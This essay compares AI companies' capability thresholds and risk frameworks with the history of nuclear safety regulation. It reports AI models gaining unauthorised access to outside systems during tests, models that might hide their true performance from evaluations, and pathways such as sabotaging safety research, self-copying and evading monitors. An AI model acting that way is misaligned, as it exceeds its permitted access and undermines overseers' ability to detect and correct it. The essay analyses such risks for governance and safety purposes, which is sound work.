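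Some companies put numbers on severity. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, these companies stated the damage but left out the probability. No company set a standard such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, which would be much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe.

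The scores measure companies' written policies, and some companies may do better or worse in practice. Stelling's group also assessed Anthropic's 2025 policy, the version before the February rewrite, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The lack of numbers is still hard to dispute, since anyone can check the frameworks for them. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four categories.

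### Training compute, capability and risk

Some laws use a simpler kind of threshold, the amount of computation that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb for this is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

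A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, without dangerous experiments. But compute measures what went into a model, much as Teller's formula used a reactor's power, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. Compute thresholds are therefore most useful for deciding which models deserve closer attention, while capability thresholds are based on what the finished model can do.

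A risk threshold also has to account for who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model, so they cross the same capability thresholds, but releasing Mythos to everyone would presumably be more dangerous than releasing Fable.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive explained the November pause, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. This is a good reason not to quote a single probability for AI in general, but it doesn't count against risk thresholds, since a reactor's core damage frequency also depends on how people design and run the plant.

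### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines elements of capability and risk thresholds. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office a framework explaining how they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines a series of measurable tiers. It must define them by capability, and may add estimates of risk or evidence of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also justify its choice of tiers and leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable with that margin, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced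 the risk to an acceptable level.

The Code separately requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may do so in words rather than numbers. A developer could describe a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact and still base its decision on tiers that contain no probability.

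## Whether capability thresholds resemble design-basis criteria

In February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought nuclear and aviation specialists together with AI developers to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought it would be hard to set probabilistic limits like those in aviation because AI systems are new, keep changing and have very general uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

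That objection suggests a longer argument:

1. The AEC's design-basis criteria and the AI companies' capability thresholds both set conditions in advance without calculating a probability.
2. The AEC and the companies did this because nobody could yet calculate one.
3. Both left out dangers that were not on their lists.
4. Capability thresholds are therefore at an early stage, and will mature as the nuclear criteria did.

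The similarities are mostly real, but the prediction doesn't follow from them. Design-basis criteria also include a limit that the protections must meet, which capability thresholds usually lack.

Few people have examined this comparison closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the early bomb, arms races or international bodies. A small and fairly recent group deals with domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds these works optimistic about building on proven systems.

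### Conditions without a probability

A plant owner must show by calculation that the cladding temperature would stay within 2,200 °F after a large pipe break, however rare such breaks are. Anthropic likewise strengthens its safeguards when a model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, without first estimating how many novices will try.

Judgments about likelihood still influenced both sets of rules, through the AEC's choice of which accidents to treat as credible and Anthropic's interpretation of its test results. The resemblance is real but shallow, since a speed limit has the same features.

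Design-basis criteria state their conditions more precisely than capability thresholds do. For a pipe break, the regulator specifies the range of breaks to consider, the additional equipment failure to assume and much of the calculation method. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often leave it unclear whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. A company that tests only with novices may underestimate what an expert could do.

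Some companies set more exact thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A benchmark score clearly shows whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it is harder to tell what the score implies about a real attack.

### Why nobody calculated the probability

In 1953, General Electric tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster and gave up within eight months. AI developers have similar difficulties, because they have few incidents to count and their models keep changing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defends capability thresholds as workable proxies for roughly these reasons. It describes risk thresholds as more principled, because they limit risk directly, but harder to evaluate.

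Difficulty may not be the only reason companies don't publish estimates. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer suspect that companies withhold them because honest estimates would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. All three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, and offer little direct evidence about motives. But difficulty alone can't explain why none of the twelve companies in Stelling's review set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, since testers can measure that rate.

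The AEC's decision not to publish the 1965 accident study suggests that it had mixed motives too. Capability thresholds therefore still resemble design-basis criteria, though the comparison reflects less well on both.

A more important difference is that AI developers already have a method the AEC lacked. Nobody had invented the fault tree when the AEC proposed the maximum credible accident in 1959, but engineers had been using fault trees for about 60 years by the time Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) shows how analysts could adapt them to AI, for example by tracing a disinformation campaign back through the failures that would let it succeed. But developers have little data and no well-understood system to apply the method to, and they will not necessarily gain either with time.

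### Dangers missing from the list

When the AEC adopted its general design criteria in 1971, it acknowledged that it had not yet developed any for common-cause failures. In the policy that Collman and colleagues reviewed in 2025, Anthropic similarly recognised highly persuasive AI models as a potential risk but left them out of its commitments, saying it did not understand the capability well enough.

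Collman and colleagues consider this typical of the industry. They compare the companies to people walking into a minefield who try to avoid the mines they can detect but make no allowance for the others. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

The containment building partly solved this problem for reactor designers, because it did not depend on knowing the cause of a release. Some of AI developers' protections are similarly general. A company that keeps a model's weights secure can withdraw the model or add new filters when someone discovers an unexpected danger. But a classifier trained to recognise questions about biological weapons may do nothing about other kinds of danger. It resembles the restraints that plant owners installed to stop broken pipes from whipping, which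 help only in the accident they were built for.

Touzet and colleagues call a fixed list of accidents unworkable for AI. People can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, and developers discover new abilities as models improve. Models may also find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test an event such as losing control of an AI system. These are good reasons to doubt that any list will be complete, but the AEC's list was never complete either.

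The harm that omitted scenarios could cause is a stronger reason for concern. A reactor core holds a known amount of radioactive material, so Teller's committee could estimate the harm from a large release without knowing what would cause it. Nobody knows the maximum harm an AI model could cause.

### An ability without an acceptance limit

The table compares the analysis of a large pipe break with a typical threshold for biological weapons.

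| Part of the analysis | Large pipe break | Biological weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A cooling pipe breaks, up to the largest in the system | A person with basic technical training seeks the model's help |
| Additional failure | One safety component does not work | Usually unspecified |
| Test | Calculation of how well the emergency cooling performs | Tests of the model's ability, and attempts to defeat its safeguards |
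| Acceptance limit | Cladding no hotter than 2,200 °F, among other limits | Usually nothing measurable |

The most important difference is that capability thresholds lack an acceptance limit, which for a reactor defines what it means to survive the accident. Crossing a capability threshold only triggers stronger safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues found almost no measurable requirements in any framework for how well safeguards against misuse must work.

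Ziosi and colleagues explain that because companies use capabilities as a proxy for risk, their safeguards are no longer tied directly to concrete accidents or harms, which makes the safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. An engineer can't calculate how much water an emergency pump must deliver by knowing only that the reactor is powerful; the engineer has to know which pipe has broken. Similarly, a company that knows its model can "significantly help" a novice still doesn't know how many dangerous answers its filters can safely miss. Touzet and colleagues make the related point that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not the result.

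Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that nuclear regulators use proxies too, such as cladding temperature and core damage frequency. These thresholds also have practical advantages. The OECD session noted that governments and other organisations can test capabilities as well as the developer can. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the only mechanisms by which a company might refuse to release a model.

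This is a good answer to general objections to proxies, but a proxy is only as useful as the evidence connecting it to the harm. Engineers can heat cladding in a laboratory to find out when it becomes brittle. AI companies have gathered similar evidence from trials in which volunteers plan a weapon with a model's help. These trials show whether the plans improve, but they can't show how often a better plan would lead to a successful attack.

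A company could set an acceptance limit without estimating how likely an attack is. For example, it could give outside testers 200 hours and a technique that defeats one of the model's safeguards, then release the model only if the remaining safeguards block at least 98 of 100 dangerous requests. Like a design-basis analysis, this hypothetical criterion specifies an event, an additional failure and a limit. Someone would still have to justify the choice of 98.

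Many companies instead judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as earlier models or those of competitors. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed this way, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* raises the same concern. Suppose a company allows each new model to add 10 percent to the risk from the one before. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high, although every model met the limit. The NRC guards against this in Regulatory Guide 1.174 by limiting a plant's total risk as well as each increase.

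### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a pipe break in a nuclear plant, misuse of an AI model involves a person who can search for gaps in the safeguards. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, someone who makes 2,000 independent attempts has an 86 percent chance of getting at least one through. Touzet and colleagues point out, in an example about phishing, that real attempts are not independent because attackers learn from their failures. Attackers can also publish what they learn. A widely shared jailbreak resembles a common-cause failure because one discovery can defeat the same safeguard in every conversation.

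Reactors were also easier to understand than AI models. By 1955 physicists had a one-line formula for decay heat. AI developers train a model on data and do not design its internal parts, so they have no comparable blueprint to calculate from. Reactors were not fully understood either. The AEC was surprised in 1971 when steam kept emergency water out of a test vessel, and the operators at Three Mile Island turned off pumps that they needed. Collman and colleagues expect that highly capable models, unlike pumps, will be able to hide their true performance during a test. A capability threshold would then fail when the company most needed it.

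Nuclear regulators have deterministic rules about adversaries, but these rules cover plant security rather than accident safety. The NRC requires owners to defend against a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to resist. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) mentions that the financial sector also uses "design basis threats". *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes two long-standing nuclear security strategies: defense in depth, and a graded approach in which protection depends on how sensitive the target is.

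Adaptive opponents make a design-basis criterion for AI harder to write, but not impossible. People who attack a nuclear plant risk their lives and can hardly rehearse on it, while anyone with an account can probe a public AI model cheaply and repeatedly. The criterion would have to specify how much time and skill the attackers have, and the company would have to retest the model whenever someone found a new technique.

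### Who decides what is acceptable

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries as of late 2024. In the four older industries, public authorities define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the definition. AI companies were choosing both the acceptable risk and how to measure it, which Behrens and Özcan call "an inversion" of good practice. In their example, a model could help a science student create a pathogen. Under the policies of the time, Anthropic would have halted both development and deployment, while OpenAI would have halted only deployment. Two reactor owners under the same regulator could not choose different rules.

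Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to show a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year, but this overstates how strict the number is, because the agency's safety goals do not bind owners. Their main point still holds, because the AEC and the NRC had power over owners with or without numerical limits. The AEC, for example, turned down the small reactor at Piqua because it lacked a containment building. Anthropic, by contrast, could narrow its own security standard eight days before it first had to meet it. The EU's Code of Practice gives an outside authority some role, but developers still define their own risk tiers.

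*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues more broadly that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with capability evaluations while keeping the old vocabulary. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured argument that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's framework described using one to help set the target. The paper contrasts this with safety integrity levels, an engineering scale on which a level 3 protection may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed.

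They also object to testing a model's general abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for "generic" vehicles. This objection is strongest for military systems, the paper's main subject, because the armed forces can say what they want a system to do. It is less helpful for biological misuse, where the danger comes from a use the developer never intended and can't fully specify.

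If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, capability thresholds depart from a mature discipline rather than being an early stage of one. The history gives them considerable support, since the AEC had no comparable discipline to depart from. They are also right that someone should set the target before the company presents its evidence. But no working method existed for measuring the risk of biological misuse, so companies did not abandon one.

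Their account of how society should set limits relies on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and let others decide what is acceptable. But he also recommended limits for nuclear power, including an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. The NRC's later goal for prompt deaths, 5 × 10⁻⁷, was 200 times stricter. Experts with a stake in an industry can usefully propose limits if someone else is free to reject those limits.

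Khlaaf and Myers West also say that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. This is truer of the NRC's 1986 safety goals than of the AEC's early criteria. AEC staff and advisers based those criteria on their own judgment while the agency was promoting the nuclear industry. In this respect the early AEC was more like today's AI companies than one might expect of a public agency.

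### The Hanford formula as a closer match

The formula that Teller's committee applied at Hanford may resemble capability thresholds more closely than design-basis criteria do, though none of these sources proposes the comparison. The committee required more empty land as a reactor's power increased, and AI companies require stronger safeguards as a model's abilities increase. Both rules base their requirements on the size of the hazard, without requiring anyone to show that the protections would withstand a particular event.

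Both also provide a rough answer before a better one is possible. The formula gave owners no credit for a tighter containment. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly criticizes AI frameworks for setting out what developers must do as capability rises but specifying little about who may obtain that capability. Anthropic does restrict access in practice, for example by offering Mythos only to vetted users.

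The match is imperfect, and in some ways the formula was the better rule. Operators could measure a reactor's power accurately, but capability evaluations may miss abilities that a user later draws out. Distance also protects people even if all the equipment fails. And the committee started from a level of harm, the dose to people outside the circle, while most AI companies have not started from a level of harm in designing their safeguards.

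A rule that matches protection to the hazard isn't necessarily primitive. The graded approach in nuclear security works this way, and it has been used for decades alongside more detailed analysis. But if the Hanford formula is the right comparison, AI companies have not yet reached the design-basis stage, let alone the probabilistic one.

### Whether the stages come in order

Anyone who predicts that capability thresholds will mature is assuming that other technologies repeat the sequence of nuclear regulation. American regulators moved from rules based on distance to rules based on specified accidents and then on probabilities, but they kept the older rules and sometimes returned to them. The station blackout rule of 1988 was deterministic, and so is the site test that the NRC proposed in July 2026.

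Other industries followed different paths. Touzet and colleagues examined five and found a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic methods in each. Aviation fits the nuclear sequence fairly well. Between the late 1990s and the 2010s, its regulators moved from fixed design rules towards managing risks by likelihood and severity. They kept some fixed rules, such as requiring that an aircraft can still climb safely after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off. The sequence is not exact, because by 1988 American regulators already limited the probability of the most serious failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. In finance, banks rely mainly on probabilistic estimates of their losses, and regulators use fixed scenarios such as a severe recession as a backstop.

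The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, almost reverses the sequence. It certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, so they do not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification. Engineers do use probabilities for some new submarine technologies that lack such evidence, including for the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries. A lack of probabilities can therefore reflect a deliberate choice by experienced people.

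Rules also tend to change for reasons other than age. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries adopted risk thresholds late, often only after a disaster. Congress passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho failed. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich argues from the history of nuclear weapons controls that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The same was partly true of reactor criteria. The AEC softened its draft containment requirement between 1965 and 1971. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

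Hatz argues that nuclear history can supply useful concepts and warnings even if its institutions would not transfer, so these differences are not a reason to abandon the comparison. "Acceptance limit" and "common-cause failure," for example, are useful for AI safeguards whether or not AI regulation repeats the AEC's history. Hatz also reports the objection that nuclear history is a single case, so we cannot see how it would have gone under other conditions. This is a strong objection to using that history to forecast what AI companies will do.

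Among the five industries, cybersecurity probably has the most in common with AI misuse. Despite decades of incidents, one of its most widely used tools, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, mainly rates how severe a weakness is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. Many companies do not share data about breaches, and attackers adapt so quickly that models built on past attacks go out of date. Insurers are pushing for estimates in dollars, but the methods often assume that losses are independent, even though one attack can spread across many systems. If AI misuse follows the same course, companies could still be using capability thresholds decades from now, without the kind of failure data that made reactor calculations useful.

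## Whether probabilistic criteria are credible for AI yet

Even without much failure data, AI developers could use rough probabilities to help set capability thresholds. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out where their capability thresholds should be, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to settle such decisions directly.

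### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The step in between is a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Suppose a company decides that its AI model may add no more than 10⁻⁴ a year to the frequency of catastrophic biological attacks. Its analysts estimate four factors (all figures here are invented).

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups a year that seek the model's help with a biological weapon | 10 |
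| Share of them that get past the filters | 0.01 |
| Chance that such a group then makes a working weapon | 0.01 |
| Chance that the weapon causes a catastrophe | 0.01 |

The product is 10⁻⁵ a year, a tenth of the limit. The third factor depends most directly on the model's ability. If the other factors stay fixed, the third can rise to 0.1 before the product reaches the limit of 10⁻⁴, so the company would set its capability threshold at the level of ability that gives a group a one in ten chance of making a working weapon.

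The same calculation shows how effective the safeguards must be above the threshold. If a later model raises the chance of success to one half, the filters can let through no more than 0.2 percent of groups. The NRC used calculated risk in a similar way when it set the number of hours a plant must withstand a loss of AC power under its station blackout rule. Koessler and colleagues write that most industries compare risk estimates directly with a limit, and they mention American nuclear regulation as an exception.

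Deriving a capability threshold this way does not remove the uncertainty in the risk estimate. If 100 groups a year seek the model's help instead of 10, the correct threshold is 0.01, and the model in the example has already reached it. Koessler and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that risk thresholds should inform, but not determine, where companies set capability thresholds.

### Attempts at the calculation

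Several groups have since tried to build the risk models that this proposal needs. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on finding the scenarios. Assessors consider what hazards each aspect of an AI system, such as its capabilities, could create. They sample the possible hazards because there are too many to examine them all. They then trace causal chains forward from the system to a harm, and backward from a harm to its possible sources. A workbook guides them through these steps, and they document the reasoning behind their estimates, but the procedure can't supply the missing data.

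Researchers at SaferAI and elsewhere have gone further in quantifying AI risk, mostly for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study, used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. The experts looked at AI models' results on a set of hacking challenges and estimated the probability that an attacker using such a model would succeed.

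A larger project followed in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it in nine models of cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, judged how these quantities would change with an AI model's benchmark scores. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from these estimates to get a range for the total risk.

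The researchers found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, although the reasons differed between the nine models. The benchmark scores are measurements, but the link between a score and a real attack is mostly judgment. Adding simulated experts produces more estimates but no new observations. The researchers present the work as an early step towards the quantitative methods of industries such as nuclear power, which seems a fair description.

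*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026, proposes Bayesian networks instead. In these networks, each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it, and analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. The paper's case study on phishing separates the effect of AI into measurable parts, such as how convincing the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to each victim, how many they send and how well defenders' tools catch them. The paper shows how to combine these parts but does not propose a definitive threshold.

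One developer, Anthropic, has published an argument with much the same structure in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report deals partly with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that sabotages safety research and one that copies itself to outside computers. The company breaks down the expected harm by type of misalignment and considers how likely each type is, how much harm it could do and whether staff would stop it in time.

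This has the outline of a PRA, but Anthropic expresses the likelihoods in words rather than numbers. It judges undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally to be "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment to be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

### A median below the limit and a mean above it

Numbers can be misleading too, if a company reports only its central estimate. Return to the four factors in the biological weapons example, and suppose the analysts are 90 percent confident that each lies between a tenth of its estimate and ten times its estimate. Each estimate is the median of a lognormal distribution, and the errors in the four are independent. The spread of each factor, measured as a standard deviation on the scale of natural logarithms, is:

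σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

Independent errors partly cancel, so multiplying four such factors doubles the spread instead of quadrupling it. The product has a σ of 2.80, and its 90 percent range runs from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, or from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ a year. The mean is much higher than the median:

mean = 10⁻⁵ × e^(2.80² / 2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year

The median is a tenth of the company's limit of 10⁻⁴, while the mean is five times the limit. There is about a 21 percent chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit. Capping the three factors that are probabilities at 1 lowers the mean by only about 3 percent. A company that promised to keep the risk "below 10⁻⁴" without specifying the median or the mean could use the median and report that this model had passed.

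More research would help if it reduced the uncertainty in enough factors. If the company established one factor exactly, and its median stayed the same, the mean would fall to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is still above the limit. With two factors known exactly, the mean would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

However, the errors are probably not independent. The same experts may have estimated all four factors, and people who overestimate how well filters work may also overestimate how hard it is to make a weapon. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the top of the range would be about 1,450 times the median instead of 100 times, and the chance of exceeding the limit would rise to about 30 percent.

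### Failure data and short-lived models

The reactor cases suggested five conditions for relying on a calculated frequency. The hardest for AI developers to meet is probably the need for data from similar equipment in similar use. Developers have begun to collect data on incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

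These figures do not give a useful failure rate. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The larger set includes many transcripts in which the model probably had no internet access and so could not break into anything. The four cases were also unlike ordinary use, because testers told the models they were in a simulation and ran them without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

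People also disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. An analyst has to settle this before deciding which frequency the incidents count towards.

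Other developers have had incidents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI said in August it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. If they do so consistently, analysts may eventually have a record similar to the 19,400 reactor event reports used in the NRC's early study of near misses.

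Data on real attacks become outdated quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work of an espionage campaign. A success rate estimated from the first kind of attack would be of little use for predicting the success of the second.

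Researchers therefore rely on expert elicitation for many of the missing numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes that the NRC has used this method successfully. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because nuclear experts can usually start from decades of component data. Experts estimating the rarest AI harms may be more like those of 1957, some of whom refused to give the AEC a number for the chance of a major reactor accident. According to the paper, developers will probably depend less on expert judgment as they run more trials of how much a model helps an attacker.

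Rapid model turnover worsens the data shortage. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. By the 3/N rule, ten weeks without a serious incident shows only that such incidents happen less than about 16 times a year. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at release. Company assessments let evaluators combine evidence from several models, but only if the models are alike in the ways that matter.

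AI developers have better data than reactor owners on small, frequent failures. A company can run three million automated attacks on a filter. If none succeeds, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million attacks of that kind would get through. The company still wouldn't know how often an attacker would invent a different kind of attack.

### Scenarios that the list omits

Anthropic explicitly claims completeness in its risk report, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". It bases this claim largely on its own efforts to think of ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Such efforts are necessary, but Rasmussen's team also made a serious effort, and later analysts still found failures that the team had not fully recognised.

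Analysts can also list the right danger but wrongly assume that a protection against it is working. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for 11 months in a system used by contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. Analysts who assumed that 1 percent of dangerous requests got past the filters would have underestimated that share by a factor of 100 for those exchanges. Similarly, maintenance workers at Three Mile Island had left valves closed that the backup pumps needed open.

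The harm from the missing classifiers was probably limited, since contractors are a much smaller and more identifiable group than the public. But the gap lasted for most of a year, and the company downgraded its February risk assessment after finding it. A risk model needs to allow for staff wrongly believing that a safeguard is on, and there is little data for estimating how often that happens.

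Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She works at METR, which investigates such questions, so she has a stake in more outside investigation. The incidents partly support her argument, because Anthropic missed its fourth case and found it only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

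### Copies that fail together

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An analyst who treated them as four independent failures would overestimate how much the company learned about other causes.

Copies of an AI model are an extreme case of common-cause failure because they have the same weights. Suppose a company uses one model to check another's actions for harm, and the checker misses one harmful action in 100. A second checker would cut the misses to one in 10,000 if the two failed independently. But a copy that sees the same information will tend to miss the same actions, so the rate may stay close to one in 100. A checker from another developer should miss fewer of the same actions, but it may have been trained on much of the same data.

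Anthropic's argument about misalignment partly depends on independence between attempts. The company reasons that, for most kinds of harm, a misaligned model would probably make more than one attempt, that many of the attempts would be monitored, and that staff would probably notice at least one. If monitors have only a 5 percent chance of catching each attempt, and the chances are independent, they have a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one in 100. But if there is a one in ten chance that the monitors can't recognise this kind of behaviour at all, the overall chance of catching at least one attempt stays below 90 percent, however many the model makes.

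Several of the company's other claims depend on its judgment that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that judgment is wrong, the absence of observed misalignment is much less reassuring, and the risk rises in several parts of the argument. A Bayesian network could represent this dependence by linking one variable for covert capabilities to the variables for those claims, but someone would still have to estimate a number for how strong the dependence is.

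### METR's reviews

AI developers have made more progress on independent review than on the other conditions, though reviewers have had no common standard to apply. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. In March, METR (2026) found problems with the strength of the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and with the sensitivity of the company's alignment tests. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low". Both times, Anthropic planned revisions and METR updated its review to cover them.

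METR's October review is the most relevant to misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July. They agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

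The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would give a verdict of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. A verdict of "low" would then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 16 percent. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also stops applying as models improve, and Anthropic had already completed a newer model by the time the review came out.

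The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing.

Reviewers have since gained much better access. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over their published analysis of risk, but it kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most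 informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

This may be a legitimate reason for the redactions, but they prevent other experts from checking METR's judgment. The Rasmussen team's calculation was hard to find, but it was in the published appendices, so Lewis's group could show that the team had used an arbitrary square root. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer who saw it might well have reached a different conclusion.

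### Auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also agreed with the White House's AI task force to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to prevent models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by then.

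The commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines also require each company to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The NRC also set limits on risk before it had a guide to PRA quality, but in the meantime its own staff could refuse a request.

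Cotra, who wrote before the companies agreed these dates, thinks that talk of audits is premature. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change.

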